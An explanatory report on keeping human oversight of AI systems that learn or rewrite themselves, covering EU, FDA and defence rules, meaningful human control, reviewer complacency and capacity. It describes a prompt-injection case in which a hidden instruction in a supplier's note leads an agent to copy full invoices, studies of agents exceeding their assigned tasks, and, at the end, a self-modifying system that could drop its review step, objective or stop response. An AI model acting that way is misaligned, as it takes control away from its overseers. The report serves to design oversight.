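*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the Brussels think tank CERRE in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then feeds it performance reviews, uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to count as substantial if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

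Other changes are harder to classify. The department might use the system for all its vacancies, or retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which could make it slightly better for some groups of applicants and worse for others. It might also use the vendor's settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. That would leave the code and training data unchanged but could still change the risk to applicants. A plan that covered only what the system learns would miss this change, because people make it.

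CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, but fewer later changes then count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. The EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on the term in June 2026.

### Stopping, feedback loops and postponed dates

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must also be able to stop it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they need a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state (a term ISO/IEC TS 8200 also uses), and they must be able to disregard or reverse its output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not separately require a way to freeze the system's learning or restore an earlier version, which an owner would also need if the system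 had learned something harmful.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence those systems' future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this cycle, in which a model's outputs change the distribution of the data it later receives.

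The X-ray tool could easily fall into such a loop. Suppose 100 patients have the disease and the tool finds 95. Doctors rarely examine the other five further, so they discover the disease in only two of them. The hospital's records show 97 sick patients, of whom the tool found 95, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 95%. The next round of training treats the three undiscovered patients as healthy, and the tool learns to miss more people like them. The hospital can break the loop by giving a random sample of patients a second examination even when the tool has raised no alert.

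These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 43 is in a section that kept its starting date of 2 August 2026, but it will have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

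Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This is a problem for systems that learn, because an older system has had no initial assessment under the Act at which its provider could have registered planned changes.

Medical devices that continue to learn come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation as well as the AI Act. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the two laws fit together for these devices. Its central question is whether changes a device makes to itself trigger a new assessment. If the Medical Device Regulation requires one, the AI Act's exemption may be of little use to the manufacturer.

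### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027 to products such as industrial robots. In the preamble, the European Union explains that newer machines can learn to perform new actions within their defined tasks. The regulation therefore sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

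The manufacturer has to assess the hazards that such a machine's intended evolution might create, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on the market. This assessment also sets the limits of the safety functions. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also meet three requirements:

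- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data about safety-related decisions by its software, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.
- It must allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A robot arm that learns to stack boxes faster may take a shorter path within its enclosure, but it must not learn to swing over the fence, however much time this saves. It might also learn to save time by waiting less before it enters an area it shares with people. If a shorter wait could hurt somebody, the manufacturer has to prevent the robot from changing that setting.

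The regulation's rules on stopping are more detailed than the AI Act's. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. An emergency stop, where one is required, must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation also treats the emergency stop as a backup, so manufacturers can't use it to make up for weak limits on learning.

The trigger for a new assessment is narrower than in the AI Act. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. If a robot learned to move slightly more dangerously, the change might not count as substantial, but it could still break the rule against hazardous changes. The preamble puts the duty to reassess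 on the person who carries out the modification, which is harder to apply to a robot that retrains itself than to a mechanic who installs a bigger motor.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only machines that learn after they go into service or also the far more common models that finish learning beforehand. The answer matters because an outside body must take part in assessing any self-evolving component that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when somebody comes near. If the term covers both, a person detector used this way would need outside assessment even if its weights never changed after training.

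The Digital Omnibus also removed most machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The rules on self-evolving behaviour may therefore apply without those requirements for about a year and a half.

### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. At the end of 2022, Congress expressly allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three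 parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It also states whether software or people will carry them out, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals.
2. **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It includes the performance that each new version has to reach.
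3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.

A version that fails the protocol's tests doesn't go into service under the plan. Changes also have to stay within the device's intended use. An update that made the X-ray tool work with another manufacturer's scanner could qualify if the plan named such scanners and set out how to test them, but an update that let the tool diagnose heart disease would need its own authorisation.

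The FDA accepted a plan of this kind before Congress acted, when it authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020. This software helps nurses and other medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It analyses the picture as the user moves the probe, shows them how to adjust it, and indicates when the image is good enough. The manufacturer's plan covered future modifications. In one study supporting the authorisation, eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound scanned 240 patients, and nearly 99% of the scans were good enough to judge the size of the heart's left ventricle. Results like these give a manufacturer a baseline for judging later versions.

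The US arrangement is stricter than the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools, because a regulator examines the plan before the first change. It also covers devices that don't learn by themselves, such as one whose model engineers retrain twice a year, whereas the exemption in Article 43(4) is for systems that continue to learn.

### Retesting weapons and aircraft after learning

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Testers check that the weapon still has its safety features and still works as intended, partly by repeating tests it passed before the change (regression testing).

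The directive requires more tests when a system's operating state changes. It also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The officials must review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it substantially different.

Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not exempt learning that the developer planned in advance. A weapon that learned continually during a mission would soon be in a state that nobody had tested. The armed forces would probably have to let it learn only between missions, then test and freeze it before the next one. This would make the weapon somewhat less adaptable, but its mistakes can kill people before anyone can restore the earlier version.

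The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only models that finish learning before they are used in flight.

### How small permitted losses add up

A plan can approve every step and still allow a bad result. The X-ray tool starts with a sensitivity of 95%, and each new version must keep at least 99% of the previous version's sensitivity. If every update loses the full 1%, then after 20 updates the sensitivity is

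95% × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 78%

The original version missed 50 of 1,000 patients with the disease, and the latest misses about 223. With monthly updates, this decline takes less than two years, even though every update has complied with the plan.

The solution is to compare each new version with the original. If a version must keep at least 99% of the original sensitivity, the limit is 94.05%. The first update just passes, while the second, at 93.1%, fails and never goes into service. A hospital that accepts a total loss of 3% could set the limit at 92.15%, so that three such updates would pass and the fourth would fail. In both cases people choose the maximum total loss, so it doesn't depend on the number of updates.

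Comparing with the original also makes the loss easier to see. If the stored set contains X-rays from 500 sick patients, chance typically moves the measured sensitivity by about one percentage point, so a one-point loss from a single update is hard to distinguish from chance. After ten updates the loss is about nine points, which chance can't plausibly explain.

The hospital's own records would be a poor substitute for the stored set. If doctors find two in five of the patients the tool misses, the sensitivity calculated from those records will be about 90%, when the real figure is 78%. The stored set needs X-rays from patients whose condition was established independently of the tool.

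Some of the rules already require a fixed baseline. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device after each modification with the original, unmodified version. Many US manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the 2022 law requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA authorised, not one changed under the plan. Otherwise, small losses could pass from one company's product to the next.

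In the EU, CERRE describes the initial conformity assessment as the reference point for later changes. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and to design the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A tool whose instructions state a sensitivity of 95% could hardly meet this standard if its sensitivity fell to 78%, even if every update had followed the plan.

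A baseline can also become outdated. After five years, the stored X-rays may come from scanners that the hospital no longer uses, and a version that does well on them may do badly on current patients. Repeatedly testing on the same images also favours versions that happen to suit them. The hospital can keep a working copy of the original tool and run it and the updated version on recent cases. If the original has also become worse, the patients or the equipment have probably changed, and the hospital needs to reconsider the baseline as well as the update.

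### When every part stays within its limit

Limits on single parameters may also fail to limit what the parameters do together. Return to the robot arm, and suppose its plan allows the moving mass, including the load, to rise by up to 20% and the speed to rise by up to 20%. The energy it could transfer in a collision is

½ × mass × speed²

The arm starts with a moving mass of 10 kg and a speed of 1 metre per second, and the manufacturer has found collisions acceptable up to 7.5 joules.

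| Change | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 kg | 1.0 m/s | 5.0 J |
| Heavier load only | 12 kg | 1.0 m/s | 6.0 J |
| Higher speed only | 10 kg | 1.2 m/s | 7.2 J |
| Both | 12 kg | 1.2 m/s | 8.64 J |

Both parameters are within their limits in the last row, but the energy has risen by 73% and is above the safe level. An engineer who tested each change separately would have approved both. The manufacturer could tighten both limits until even the worst combination was safe, but this would also rule out harmless changes such as a 20% higher speed with the original load. Limiting the energy itself is better, since the robot can then trade speed against load.

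That works because a simple formula connects the parameters to the harm. With many parameters and no formula, people have to test combinations of values. Ten parameters, each with a lowest and a highest permitted value, have 1,024 combinations of extremes, and thirty have more than a billion. A neural network can have millions of weights, and limits on each of them would reveal little about what the network does. For such a system, the useful limits are on its outputs and measured performance.

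Combined effects can also cross from one company's product to another's. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates the risk of an operation for each patient.
- System B advises on anaesthetic doses, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward. It raises the alarm sooner for those with a high rating from A, and later for those with a low one, so that nurses don't get too many false alarms.
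- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's predictions.

The vendor of System A releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so on its own it probably isn't a substantial modification under the AI Act. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, and the vendors of B and C tested their systems with the old ratings. Suppose System A now gives a low rating to an 80-year-old it used to rate as high-risk. Even if the new rating is more accurate, System C will wait longer before alerting a nurse, and nobody has checked whether its thresholds are still safe for such patients. System C has become less reliable although its vendor changed nothing, and its errors can affect how System D allocates beds.

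Nobody in this example has broken a plan. CERRE leaves open how "substantial modification" should apply when the risk comes from several systems together, and who should be responsible. Only the hospital sees the whole chain, so it could rerun a set of test cases through all four systems after any vendor's update. To do this, it would need notice of the updates and a way to keep the old version of A running until the tests were finished.

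The Machinery Regulation deals with the problem more directly, at least for machines designed to work together as a whole. The risk assessment must cover risks from interactions between the machines, and the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment if continued operation could be dangerous. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how planned modifications affect one another and what their combined effect is, but a manufacturer can only do this reliably for its own device.

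### What the limits cost

One complaint about these limits is that they lose much of the benefit of learning. People let a system learn because they can't foresee everything it will need to do, but a plan permits only the kinds of change that somebody foresaw. If the X-ray tool found an early sign of heart disease, its plan would stop it from reporting this to doctors.

Defenders of such plans can answer that the realistic alternative is often a separate approval for each change. If an approval took six months and the company could seek only one at a time, it could update the X-ray tool twice a year, compared with twelve times under a plan. The company can still apply for approval to use the discovery about heart disease, though this delays the improvement.

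Fixing limits in advance is a convincing approach for a device with a narrow purpose. Its developers know which changes are likely, can measure whether a new version is better, and know when to ask for permission. Some benefit is still lost, because a small improvement outside the plan of permitted changes may not be worth the cost of an application. A company can reduce this loss by writing a broader plan, but it then has to show that a wider range of changes would be safe.

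The complaint is stronger for general-purpose AI. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment defining its purpose, so there is no baseline for judging later changes. If its developer adds planning and the ability to use other software, it may begin to contribute to high-risk work such as hiring, even though no one deployed it for that. A developer could hardly list in advance all the useful ways such a system might change, and making that list is even harder for an agent that rewrites its own code.

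Developers of such agents can instead permit any change that passes a set of acceptance tests, and keep a few limits that no change may remove. This preserves most of the benefit of learning, although whether limits that people set months earlier amount to human control is a separate question. The result also depends on what the tests contain. If the X-ray tool could change anything as long as its sensitivity stayed above 94%, it could meet that requirement by alerting doctors about every patient. A limit on false alarms would prevent this, but the developers would have to think of it before the tool started doing so.

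## Whether people can use the control they hold

Limits that people set in advance take effect while nobody is watching, and writers disagree about whether this counts as human control. The longest debate has been about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Wood (2026) traces the usual term, "meaningful human control", to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who called for it "over individual attacks" in 2013. Researchers now also apply the term to cars, medicine and recruitment.

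### Tracking and tracing

At first nobody had a detailed theory of what meaningful human control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: people can always trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

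Suppose a family wants to save fuel but also needs a warm house whenever a grandmother with a weak heart is at home. Their heating system tracks these reasons if it saves fuel only while she is out. The tracing condition holds if somebody, perhaps the installer, understood that giving discomfort little weight could harm her and accepted responsibility for that choice.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs. Having a person present isn't enough either, because they may lack the information to judge what is happening or may control only a minor part of it. For example, a guard who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no real control over the decisions, even though they take part in each one.

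In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. One of their examples is a system that scores job applicants' video interviews.

| Property | What it requires | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain | Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to | The employer decides which jobs it may screen for, and considers discrimination and applicants' wish to present themselves fairly |
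| Compatible representations | People and the AI work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | "Teamwork" means the same to the employer, the applicants and the scoring model |
| Matching ability and authority | People can act on the responsibility they bear | The manager who approves the shortlist has the time and information to assess the applicants |
| Links to human decisions | People know what they are responsible for when they decide, and others can later find those decisions | A log shows who set the passing score |

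The third property amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should bear responsibility for something they have no authority over, or hold authority they are unable to use. When a system learns, a person's authority over it can become harder to use even though their job hasn't changed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that nobody can predict precisely how a learning system will behave over time. A manager who understood last year's scoring model may have the same authority over this year's but be less able to use it.

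### Limits set beforehand, or a decision at the time

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch. For example, an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The soldiers who deploy it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers are not. They can also program it to deactivate itself after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and give it a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike.

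Wood, using Sean Welsh's terms, places these soldiers in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and outside the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control over the policy loop is enough if the soldiers understand the weapon and its limitations. A rule requiring direct control of every attack would also forbid existing missile defences, which often have to react without waiting for a person.

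Wood also rejects the strict form of the tracking condition. Suppose you set your office thermostat to 72 °F (22 °C), and a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat can't detect the illness. Wood holds that you still control the thermostat, and that if the colleague falls ill, you are at fault for forgetting to change the setting.

Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand it over. The anti-tank weapon can extend a soldier's will because the soldier has to think through the whole attack beforehand. A program that recommends targets may lead a person to hand over their will, even if they approve every strike, because they see the recommendation first and may defer to it.

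Other writers want a person to decide closer to the time of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that O'Connell and Asaro insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, while Roorda thinks correct planning under NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Roff and Moyes ask for timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention, according to Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Wood's example shows why timing matters. If a road crew brings out bulldozers at night for an emergency repair, a person watching a camera might call off the attack, but a limit based on the roads being empty can't be adjusted for the crew's arrival.

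Wood replies that every weapon carries some risk of this kind, even a bullet in flight, and that the longer the time between launch and impact, the more extensive the precautions must be. This is convincing for an hour-long mission in a small area the soldiers know well, but less so for a system that runs for months, because its surroundings have much more time to change in ways nobody planned for.

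Calvert describes three policies from Amoroso and Tamburrini that combine these ideas. Under *boxed autonomy*, a person confines the system to an agreed operating area. Under *denied autonomy*, a person controls every critical event. Under *supervised autonomy*, people monitor the system constantly and intervene when necessary. A city could use all three for its heating network by letting a program adjust flows within a set range, requiring an engineer to approve any district shutdown, and keeping an operator on duty to monitor the rest.

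Continued learning weakens Wood's argument, as Wood accepts. The argument assumes that people keep ultimate control of the weapon's program, so it doesn't cover weapons that learn in the field. The soldiers chose a night attack because they knew about the bulldozer problem. If the weapon learned during the mission to attack quieter vehicles as well, their precautions would no longer match its weaknesses. Its fuel and ammunition would still limit the damage, because learning can't change them.

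Yet one of Wood's own examples is a thermostat that uses machine learning to estimate how warm its owner feels, and Wood still counts it as under the owner's control. The likely difference is that it learns only an estimate, while the owner sets the target. If so, the argument covers a heating system that learns to meet a fixed objective, but not one that can rewrite its own limits.

A system's learning also complicates the case for having people decide at the time. People have more reason to watch a system that may do something new, but they learned to recognise the mistakes of an earlier version. Calvert expects that automated vehicles can learn to respond better to human reasons, which would improve tracking. Tracing, however, becomes harder if nobody understood the version that caused an accident.

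### Time, knowledge and skill

Someone present at the right moment may still be unable to do anything useful. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid explains that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills.

Drivers of partly automated cars often lack the time to take back control. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, cites research in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in 10 seconds and more than 800 metres in 30. A driver who has to avoid a lorry 100 metres ahead therefore has no practical way to use the steering wheel.

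McDermid adds that people's knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system they are checking. A judge who receives a computer's recommendation for a prison sentence can consult case law. A doctor who knows only what the X-ray tool shows about a patient has no independent reason to disagree with it, and may click "OK" every time. People's skills also fade if they rarely use them.

McDermid argues that if people can't meet these conditions, their control lies instead in deciding whether to put the system into service. They then need good evidence beforehand that it is safe, or that an automatic off switch will work. Stock exchanges use such switches to suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. But if a system keeps learning, that evidence may describe a version that is no longer running.

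### Why a better tool can lead to worse results

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators also become complacent when a system nearly always works, and stop checking it, especially if they have other tasks. They stay more alert when the system is less reliable. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found this complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that training did little to prevent it.

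The combination of a person and a tool can therefore get worse as the tool gets better. Here is an invented example with 1,000 decisions:

| | Wrong decisions by the tool | Share the person catches | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without a tool | – | – | 22 |
| Poor tool, alert person | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good tool, complacent person | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Excellent tool, person who no longer checks | 5 | 0% | 5 |

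The good tool makes far fewer mistakes than the poor one, but more mistakes get through, and the hospital or airline would have done better with an expert alone. Some researchers conclude that in high-stakes work, a tool should generally take over a decision only if it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human. Complacency then does little harm. If no tool is good enough for the whole job, an organisation can automate only the parts that a tool does well enough and leave people to do the rest themselves.

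This condition is hard to apply to a system that optimises itself. A poor tool may pass through the dangerous middle of the table as it gradually becomes excellent. An excellent tool may get worse after an update, when nobody is checking it any more. The comparison with human experts therefore has to be repeated as the system changes, which requires some experts to keep practising without the tool.

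*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and suggests that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This makes it harder for them to drift towards the agent's proposal. It also takes longer, since they have to do much of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

### People as rubber stamps

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is effectively automated because the person in it only rubber-stamps the results. One of his cases is a program that picks out airline passengers for border police to search. The rules allow officers to ignore it, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because the police use each search to test whether the program targets the right people. He also cites an estimate that an EU border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is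 legitimate.

Facebook's content moderators had only a few seconds for each image. One algorithm chose what they saw and another checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that the company employed them partly to give the impression that people were deciding.

He lists seven things to look at:

- how much time the person has
- how well qualified they are
- how much legal liability they carry
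- how much support they get
- how far they have to adapt to the system
- whether they see all the relevant information
- whether they can change the decision, and regularly do.

Heavy liability for the person overseeing a system is a warning sign because the organisation may be using that person mainly to take the blame. The person's presence may also exempt the organisation from legal safeguards that apply only to fully automated decisions.

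The last item on the list needs careful interpretation, because even an excellent reviewer will almost always agree with a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. An organisation can test whether a reviewer catches mistakes by planting some known ones among the real cases. A reviewer who approves 15 of 20 planted mistakes isn't providing much protection, however rarely the tool is wrong.

### Experiments with people who oversee AI

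Recent experiments show that people reject some of an AI system's recommendations but don't reliably catch its mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants first identified something themselves, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of the relevant cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct recommendation.

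These low rates may partly reflect the design, since participants had to commit before they saw the recommendation. The experiment also didn't measure whether people overlook a problem when the system raises no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

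Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In their main example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

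They gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
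| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also roughly doubled the time they needed. The benefit of linking the steps is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range was from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens. Real reviewers might do worse, because they see far fewer unsafe requests and have more reason to become complacent.

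Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether setting rules beforehand helps people stop an agent from overreaching. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

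The group that approved every action blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, the group with the model 54%, and the group that set rules about 40%. After adjustment, the group that set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules settled very little on their own. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so an organisation can't rely on asking its reviewers whether they are in control.

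These figures don't show that fixed limits fail, since most participants set hardly any. They also include as excessive any action that went beyond the task, even if the participant was glad of it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, for example, which few people would call a loss of control. The groups were also not entirely random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules.

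Evidence from ordinary use is less controlled but also discouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking them first, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what would happen. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains.

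*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments above had people review changes a system was making to itself. Reviewing such changes would probably be harder, because the effect of a new weight or threshold may appear only in later decisions.

### Two hundred changes a day

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can run out of time. Suppose the program that runs a city's heating network makes 200 changes to its parameters each day, and a person needs 15 minutes to check one. Checking them all takes

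200 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

One person working eight hours can check 32 of the 200 changes, or 16%. The city would need seven people to check them all. If it told one person to approve all 200 in eight hours, that person would have 2.4 minutes for each and would probably become one of Wagner's rubber stamps.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people *in* the loop, who approve each decision, from people *on* the loop, who monitor and step in for exceptions, and people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. With 200 changes a day and one reviewer, the city can't keep a person in the loop for most of them. It could check a random sample, check only the high-risk changes, or control the acceptance test that every change must pass.

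To compare these options, suppose that 20 of the 200 changes are harmful and that the reviewer recognises every harmful change they check.

A random sample of 32 will contain about three harmful changes on average, so about 17 will take effect. But the reviewer will find at least one on more than 97% of days, and will soon know that something is wrong. Sampling is much worse at finding rare problems. If only two of the 200 changes are harmful, the reviewer will miss both on about 70% of days, and one of them could be the change that bursts the pipes.

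To check only high-risk changes, the city needs a way to identify them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a scheme that blocks some of an agent's actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them, so its results depend heavily on how well it judges both.

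Yan also tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences. With a rule that blocked one category, it failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. If the city's sorting program had the same error rates, and all 20 harmful changes were high-risk, it would send the reviewer about 17 harmful changes and 7 harmless ones. Reviewing them would take about six hours, and about three harmful changes would take effect without review.

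Yan found that sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the 14% to 11% but raised the 4% to 7%. The city's reviewer would then have about 30 changes to check, which still just fits into a day. Two harmful changes would get through, and mistakes the sorting program made with high confidence would remain.

Sorting changes by risk also misses those that are harmless separately but harmful together, as with the invoices, or the robot arm that became heavier and faster. And if low-risk changes take effect immediately while high-risk ones wait for approval, a system that optimises for quick results may come to favour changes whose risk the sorting program underrates.

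Of these options, only control of the acceptance test covers all 200 changes. The reviewer spends the day deciding what the test should measure and checking that it works. If the test stops 95% of harmful changes, one of the 20 gets through. But a test that checks only average temperatures would pass a change that saved fuel by leaving one street cold.

Even a sound test lets some harmful changes through by chance, and their effects can add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examined this in simulations of medical software that changed repeatedly. Under approval policies without a guaranteed limit on errors, accuracy regularly declined over time. Two policies with such a limit kept the decline under control and still approved most of the useful changes.

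Hossain and colleagues' results also favour an automatic check where people can define the forbidden outcome. They built a monitor that traced where an agent's files came from and blocked actions that broke the user's instructions or that it couldn't verify. For one agent, this reduced unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor also isn't affected by fatigue. The test cases differed from those in the experiment with volunteers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

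| Use of the reviewer's day | Harmful changes that take effect, out of 20 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check 32 at random | About 17 | Most individual harmful changes, and often all of the rare ones |
| Check only high-risk changes | 2 to 3, if the sorting is as good as Yan's | Changes in the wrong category, and harmful combinations |
| Control the acceptance test | 1, if the test stops 95% | Any harm the test doesn't measure, and some it passes by chance |

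The city would do best to combine them. Every change would have to pass the test, and the reviewer would spend about six hours on high-risk changes and the rest of the day checking seven others at random. If the sorting program and the test both missed the same three harmful changes a day, the reviewer would find one through random checks about every nine working days. That is too slow to prevent the harm, but the city would learn what to add to the test. Someone would also need time to maintain the test, so one person would no longer be enough.

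The city could also slow the program to 32 changes a day. One person could then check them all, but the program would need more than six working days to make the changes it now makes in one. A heating network could probably tolerate that delay for most of the year, though perhaps not during a sudden cold spell, when the program would have the most to adjust.

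## What happens to goals and the stop response when a system rewrites itself

Reviewers and acceptance tests can catch a bad change only if the system still submits its changes to them. A system that rewrites its own code could remove that step, along with its objective and its response to a stop command. Whether it has a reason to do so depends largely on how it scores a change before making it.

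In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to keep its goals. A system that judges changes by its present goal will expect to achieve less of that goal if its later versions pursue something else. For example, a chess program that rewrote itself to write poetry would win fewer games, so the change is bad by its present goal.

### Three ways to score a change of objective

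*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this argument and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of system. The heating system can illustrate all three. Its objective is still to minimise energy cost plus *w* × discomfort, with *w* at €2, and an hour of heating still costs €1.20 and avoids one degree-hour of cold. Suppose the system can now set *w* to any value, including zero. At zero it would never heat, because discomfort would add nothing to the total it minimises.

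| Kind of system | How it scores the future | Cost per hour if it keeps *w* at €2 | Cost per hour if it sets *w* to zero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the objective it will have then | €1.20 | €0 | It sets *w* to zero |
| Ignorant | By its present objective, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | €1.20 | €1.20 | It may do either |
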